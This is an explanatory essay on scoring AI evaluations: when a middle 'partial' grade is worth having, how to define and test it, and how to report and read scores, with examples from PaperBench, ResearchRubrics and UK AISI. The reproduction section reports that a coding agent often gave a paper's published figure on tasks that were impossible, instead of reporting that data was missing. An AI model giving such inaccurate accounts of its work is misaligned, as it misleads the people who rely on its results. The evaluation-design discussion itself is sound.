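Version 2's levels still seem to be in use, although OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, lists evaluations for High and Critical capabilities only. In the card's ratings, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. For self-improvement, Astra is High, while Sol "does not reach the High threshold". That rating alone doesn't show whether Sol narrowly missed the threshold or fell far short of it.

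### Coarse levels for policy readers

A minister deciding how schools should prepare for AI can't be expected to interpret hundreds of benchmark scores. The OECD points out that these scores are unclear to people outside the field, and that even AI researchers don't know how they translate into real tasks. A level from 1 to 5 with a paragraph of description is much easier to use. It can also draw on evidence that has no common unit and so can't sensibly be averaged, such as results from a robotics competition and a written test.

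Coarse levels can reflect expert judgment more accurately than precise scores. If experts can say only that a system is somewhere in the middle, a 3 is better than a 3.27, because the decimals imply precision the experts don't have.

Readers may treat the 3 as a measurement, and the OECD encourages this somewhat by presenting the indicators as a way to "systematically measure" AI. They might then conclude that AI has covered half the distance from level 1 to level 5, although nothing in the OECD's method makes the steps equal.

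The OECD's lowest levels include solved problems on which AI is often faster and more accurate than people. But a short summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes level 1 as very limited or basic functionality. Readers could easily take this to mean that AI performs a task badly if it has a low level.

Errors in the levels can also spread to research that builds on them. A paper from the OECD (2026) maps the indicators to occupations to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI. Suppose an analyst counts a job as exposed if AI has reached level 3 in both language and problem solving. If experts could reasonably rate problem solving 2 or 3, their choice decides whether every job with those requirements counts as exposed. As with a lenient grader, averaging over thousands of jobs wouldn't cancel the error.

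Coarse levels therefore seem reasonable as a guide to the descriptions behind them, but much less reasonable as numbers in a calculation. The analyst could have seen from the OECD's split rating of language models on problem solving that no single number was safe to use.

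## How to define, test and report an intermediate score in an AI evaluation

### Whether to have a middle grade

An intermediate score is worth having only if someone would act on it. If a decision depends only on full success, a yes/no grade is enough.

Yes/no scoring has one boundary instead of two, so graders have less to disagree about and evaluators have less to check. *ResearchRubrics* found higher agreement without a partial grade, and *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for a benchmark of AI research reports. The latter study compared three AI judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 decisions about whether a report covered a particular fact. It calculated agreement (macro F1) with three grades, then again with "partially satisfied" counted as not satisfied.

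| Judge | Two grades | Three grades | Estimate for "partially satisfied" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .893 | .806 | .63 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | .840 | .718 | .47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .865 | .630 | .16 |

The estimates in the last column assume that agreement on the two outer grades was as high as in the two-grade version. It was probably somewhat lower, so the estimates are probably too low. Even so, how much a middle grade lowers agreement clearly depends on the grader. DeepSeek agreed with people more than Qwen did about which facts a report fully covered, but less when the graders also had to distinguish partial coverage from none.

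Answers can still be partly right when a scale has no middle grade. Huang and colleagues count partial coverage as 0, so a report that half-explains 100 facts scores no better than one that omits them all.

A middle grade is most useful when no system fully succeeds. Suppose two agents try to reproduce 50 analyses and neither fully reproduces any, but one gets most of the figures right in 30 of them and the other in only two. Yes/no scoring gives both agents 0%. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, an account of work at UK AISI, recommends criteria for partly correct answers because such answers can show that a capability is growing before any system fully succeeds.

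This argument weakens as systems improve. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers without using a middle grade. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. They got every task right for 78.0% and 35.8% of the papers, respectively. These two yes/no rates separated the agents well, and nobody had to decide how much credit a partly reproduced paper deserves.

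### Adding up yes/no criteria

Evaluators can also record partial progress by splitting a task into many yes/no criteria and adding up the results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) does this for 20 machine-learning papers that agents must replicate without the original code. Its rubrics, developed with an author of each paper, contain 8,316 criteria in total.

Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is to replicate the paper's main contributions, and it branches into narrower and narrower requirements. The branching stops when an expert who knows the paper could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. Graders mark only the requirements at the ends of the branches, each as pass or fail. The score for every other requirement is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the score for the paper.

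Some criteria check whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The last kind would be enough to define a replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. In their main 2025 test, the best agent averaged 21.0% and the weakest 2.6%. With a single yes/no grade per paper, nearly all the agents would probably have scored zero.

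Narrow criteria also make grading easier to automate. An AI judge that cost about $66 per attempt reached a macro F1 of .83 against human grades. A human expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt. But each rubric took several weeks to write.

The bigger drawback is that the weights make the value of an intermediate score unclear again. Starace and colleagues set each weight by hand, based on the requirement's importance relative to its neighbors in the tree. This is sensible, but it can't establish how much correct code is worth without results.

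Suppose agent G writes correct code for every experiment in a paper but never runs it, while agent H completes half of the experiments and matches their results. If the weights are 40% for writing the code, 30% for running it and 30% for matching the results, G scores 40% and H scores 50%. If the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%, G scores 60% and H still scores 50%.

Something similar happens in PaperBench itself, which has a cheaper version that grades only the code criteria. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one with the same agent software. Its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so subtracting a fixed amount from a code-only score would not reliably give the full score.

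Evaluators can test how much such choices matter by recalculating the ranking with different settings. Huang and colleagues, who also combine yes/no criteria in a tree, tried eight alternatives. None reversed the order of more than two of the 120 pairs of agents by a meaningful margin. But all eight scored partial coverage as 0, so the ranking might still change if partial coverage earned credit.

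### A procedure for defining the grade

Evaluators who decide to keep a middle grade can define and test it in nine steps.

1. Name the decision that the score will serve. Choosing an agent to buy and tracking whether a capability is growing may require different middle grades. In that case, use two scores.

2. State what a middle performance must show, not just what it lacks. The judge instructions in *ResearchRubrics* require only that "some elements" be present, then list possible defects such as a lack of depth. An example in NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a software guide from the chipmaker, offers the grades "incomplete", "partial" and "complete" with no definitions at all. It is there to show the format, but users may well copy it.

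3. Write a rule for each boundary. Each rule needs a count, a tolerance or a named component that graders can check.

4. Add an example just above and just below each boundary. Typical examples help less, because graders already agree on them. In *ResearchRubrics*, adding short examples of acceptable content to the criteria raised agreement between AI judges and people on three grades by about 3 percentage points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 19 points, so longer wording isn't necessarily clearer.

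5. Give missing evidence its own code. If a test machine breaks down, that is no evidence about the agent, whereas an agent that gives up has failed. NVIDIA's evaluation software has separate codes for equipment errors and for agents that run out of time. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use a separate grade for refusals and other non-answers, and find it useful to calculate the share of correct answers both with and without them. The difference can be large. Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of the tasks in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, and leaving those out would raise its accuracy from 62.1% to 75.5%.

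6. Fix the value of the middle grade before testing, and write down the reason. Otherwise, evaluators could choose the value that favors the system they prefer. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, converts five levels of coverage to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which treats every step as equally valuable. Evaluators with no good reason for a particular number can report the grades separately, as Miske and colleagues did.

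7. Have two graders score a sample independently. If a fifth of all attempts deserve the middle grade, a random sample of 50 contains only about ten of them, and a single disagreement changes the agreement on that grade by roughly 10 points. It therefore helps to add extra attempts that look close to a boundary, on both sides of it.

8. Check agreement grade by grade, and check whether one grader is consistently more generous. An overall figure can hide both problems.

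9. Revise the rubric, test it on new attempts, and then freeze it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually need two or three rounds to refine their questions and grading guidance. If graders still can't agree on the middle grade, remove it.

### The reproduction task with a better rubric

Suppose a research group wants an agent to reproduce published analyses before a human analyst checks them. The group's first rubric is the 0–1–2 scale from the earlier examples, with a 1 described only as a partial reproduction.

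The group decides that a 1 should mean the analyst can build on the agent's work. An analyst needs ten hours to reproduce an analysis from scratch. In a small trial, analysts who started from a partial reproduction of this kind needed six. The agent's work saved them four of the ten hours, so the group values a 1 at 0.4.

The group then lists the figures that count, 12 in this case, and marks one as the headline figure. Graders rerun the agent's code on a clean machine without editing it, and count only figures that the rerun produces. A figure matches if it differs from the published value by no more than one unit in the last published digit.

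| Grade | First rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every published figure reproduced | All 12 figures match |
| 1 | Partial reproduction | The headline figure and at least five others match, but not all 12 |
| 0 | No usable result | The headline figure doesn't match, or fewer than six figures match |
| M | – | Graders can't tell, because the test equipment failed or records are missing |

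The rerun is needed because an agent that has read the paper could copy its numbers. Starace and colleagues rerun every submission for a similar reason. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. Claude Code did so every time when it had only the replication files. When it also had the paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to give the published number instead.

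The rubric also needs examples at the boundaries between scores. An attempt that matches the headline figure and five others gets a 1, while one that matches the headline figure and four others gets a 0. An attempt that matches 11 figures but misses the headline figure also gets a 0. At the upper boundary, an attempt with 11 exact matches and a twelfth figure of 0.42 instead of 0.41 gets a 2, but the same attempt gets a 1 if the twelfth figure is 0.44.

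Here is how the two rubrics treat three borderline attempts.

| Attempt | First rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Nine figures match, including the headline, and three are off by a few percent | Probably 1 | 1 |
| Sensible code crashes at the last step, before it produces any figures | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| The headline figure matches, but the agent did nothing else | 0 or 1 | 0 |

If a score of 1 earns half credit under the first rubric, the three attempts together could earn from 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on the grader. Under the rewritten rubric, they earn 0.4 points.

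The second attempt shows that a clear rule can still give a misleading score. If an analyst could fix the crash in five minutes and then finish in six hours, the attempt is as useful as many that get a 1. The group should time analysts on a few crashed attempts before it freezes the rubric. It could then give a 1 to code that works after a small repair, but it would have to define "small", and graders could disagree about which repairs qualify.

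Next, two graders test the rubric. In the earlier invented example, the graders agreed on only one of the seven attempts that either of them gave a 1. Suppose two graders now apply the new rubric to 60 new attempts. At least one grader gives a 1 to 16 attempts, and both give a 1 to 12 of those. Agreement is much better, and the four disputed attempts are worth reading. If all four disputes are about which of two tables contains the headline figure, adding one sentence to the rubric may settle them.

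### What to publish

Readers need the full rubric, the number of attempts that received each grade, the graders' agreement on each grade, and the score calculated twice, with the middle grade at its lowest value and at its highest. A grid of paired grades is the best way to report agreement because it also shows whether one grader was more generous.

Here are invented results for two agents on 100 analyses each. The scores leave out attempts with missing evidence.

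| | Agent J | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 | 54 | 60 |
| Grade 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Grade 0 | 22 | 34 |
| Missing evidence | 4 | 2 |
| Score if a 1 is worth 0 | 56.3% | 61.2% |
| Score if a 1 is worth 0.4 (chosen in advance) | 64.6% | 62.9% |
| Score if a 1 is worth 1 | 77.1% | 65.3% |

J scores higher at the value the group chose for a grade of 1, but the two agents tie when that value is about 0.3. J is the better choice only if a grade of 1 saves an analyst more than about three of the ten hours. A reader whose analysts work differently can reach a different conclusion from the same table.

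The missing evidence could also change the result. If J had failed its four missing analyses and K had fully reproduced its two, K would lead 63.6% to 62.0%. The group should rerun those six analyses before it declares a winner.

These details take little work to publish. NVIDIA's software, for example, can report how often a judge used each grade. Counts are especially useful when evaluators combine different kinds of scores. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) merges five expert ratings from 0 to 3 with a pass rate on yes/no checks into one score out of 100. A reader who sees only that total can't tell whether an agent failed the checks or received lower expert ratings.

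Some evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Developers may train models on published test answers, and some rubrics contain sensitive science. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published their instructions for an AI grader but removed the two graded examples. Such evaluators can still publish invented examples for each boundary between scores.

### Reading a result with an undefined middle grade

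The share of attempts with the top grade is still meaningful if the evaluators defined that grade. The middle grade's unclear value also doesn't undermine a ranking that stays the same whether that grade is worth 0 or 1.

*ResearchRubrics* published enough data to check this for three research systems from 2025. It reports each system's score with "partially satisfied" worth 0 and again with it worth 0.5. The score rises linearly with the value of a partial grade, so these two scores are enough to calculate the last column below.

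| System | Partial worth 0 | Partial worth 0.5 | Partial worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 61.5% | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 59.7% | 66.4% | 73.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 48.7% | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The systems rank in the same order in every column, so the ranking doesn't depend on what a partial grade is worth. The paper's claim that no system exceeds 70% depends on that value, because Gemini exceeds 70% if a partial grade is worth more than about 0.69, and OpenAI does if it is worth more than about 0.77.

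The unclear boundary could also affect the ranking. Gemini leads OpenAI by less than 2 points in every column, so a judge slightly more generous to one system's style of report could reverse their order. Perplexity trails by at least 8.6 points, a gap that is much harder to explain this way.

Many publications report only an average. If a middle grade earns half credit, an agent that averages 55% may have fully succeeded on 55% of the tasks and failed the rest, or it may have fully succeeded on only 10% and received the middle grade on the other 90%. The average therefore doesn't support the claim that the agent can do 55% of the tasks, or that it does 55% of the work in a typical task.

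Comparisons between scores from different groups of graders are also unreliable, as are claims of progress if the evaluators changed graders between two versions of a model.

A reader can sometimes avoid the problem by combining grades. *PaperRepro* (2026), which tests agents on the four-grade reproducibility scale of Hu and colleagues, explains that a paper's major findings are reproducible at grades 2, 3 and 4. A reader who only wants to know whether the major findings are reproducible can treat these three grades as one and ignore the unclear line between 2 and 3. They still need to know when an error is serious enough to make a finding irreproducible.

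If the publication doesn't settle the question, a reader should first ask the authors for the number of attempts in each grade. They almost certainly have these counts, which are enough to calculate the range of possible scores. To judge the boundaries, the reader also needs the exact instructions to graders and a few attempts that fell just inside and just outside the middle grade. The reader should also ask how the evaluators treated missing answers, whether they chose the middle grade's value before seeing the results, and how often two graders agreed on that grade.

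### How this compares with current guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), defines a rubric as a set of levels in which "each level specifies explicit criteria a response must meet". A scale that gives no criteria for its middle grade doesn't meet that definition.

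The guidance supports several of the nine steps. It advises evaluators to start from the purpose of the evaluation, compare AI graders with human judgment, record every change to a rubric, and adjust their methods on test items not used for the final results. For the human comparison, it recommends a representative sample, which is right for estimating overall accuracy but may contain too few middle grades to test those grades properly.

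The network doesn't cover how to interpret results or build new evaluations. It asks evaluators to document how they combine scores, but gives no method for choosing the value of a middle grade.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on broader guidance. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft with sections on choosing objectives, running evaluations and reporting results. The network's guidance builds on that draft. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced another draft for assessments that organizations design around their own objectives. That approach fits the advice to begin with a decision.

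Another NIST report uses statistical models, tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks, to estimate benchmark accuracy and its uncertainty. These margins of error cover chance variation but not doubt about the value of a middle grade, so evaluators should also publish the range of scores.

UK AISI has applied many of the same ideas. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe in *Long-Form Tasks* how the institute grades laboratory instructions written by language models. One task is to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. Scores run from 0 to 10, and each level requires everything in the levels below it. An AI grader works upward through the levels and stops at the first requirement the answer fails.

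Instructions that score 5 or more are considered feasible. Those that score lower lack a fundamental component and would not work without a correction. Higher scores are meant to indicate a greater chance of success in the laboratory, which gives the numbers between 0 and 10 a definite meaning. However, Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that only a few experts chose the scores and the feasibility threshold.

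Stopping at the first failure also loses information. Two answers could both get a 2 because they lack the same component, although one would otherwise have earned a 3 and the other an 8. The institute therefore calculates a second score, which gives 1 to 4 points for each rubric requirement that an answer meets, including those after the first failure. Keeping the two scores separate is better than averaging them, because nearly complete instructions can still be certain to fail.

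The grader scored each answer ten times, and the institute used the median. Two human experts then checked a sample of the answers the grader had rated feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The rubric required answers to name the vector, the DNA used to carry the new gene into the plant, but the grader often accepted a generic one. The median of ten scores can't correct a mistake the grader makes nearly every time.

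The institute checked only answers that the grader had rated feasible, so it could find out whether the grader was too generous but not whether the grader had rejected good answers. Checking a sample from both sides of the threshold would have let it look for both errors.

Pencharz and colleagues suggest asking the experts whether naming the vector matters. If it does, the rubric should explicitly reject generic vectors, and if it doesn't, the requirement should be removed. They also found that such problems tend to appear only when newer models write more detailed answers, so even a well-tested rubric may need revision later. The network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation and keeping all the answers so that evaluators can regrade older models under the new rules.
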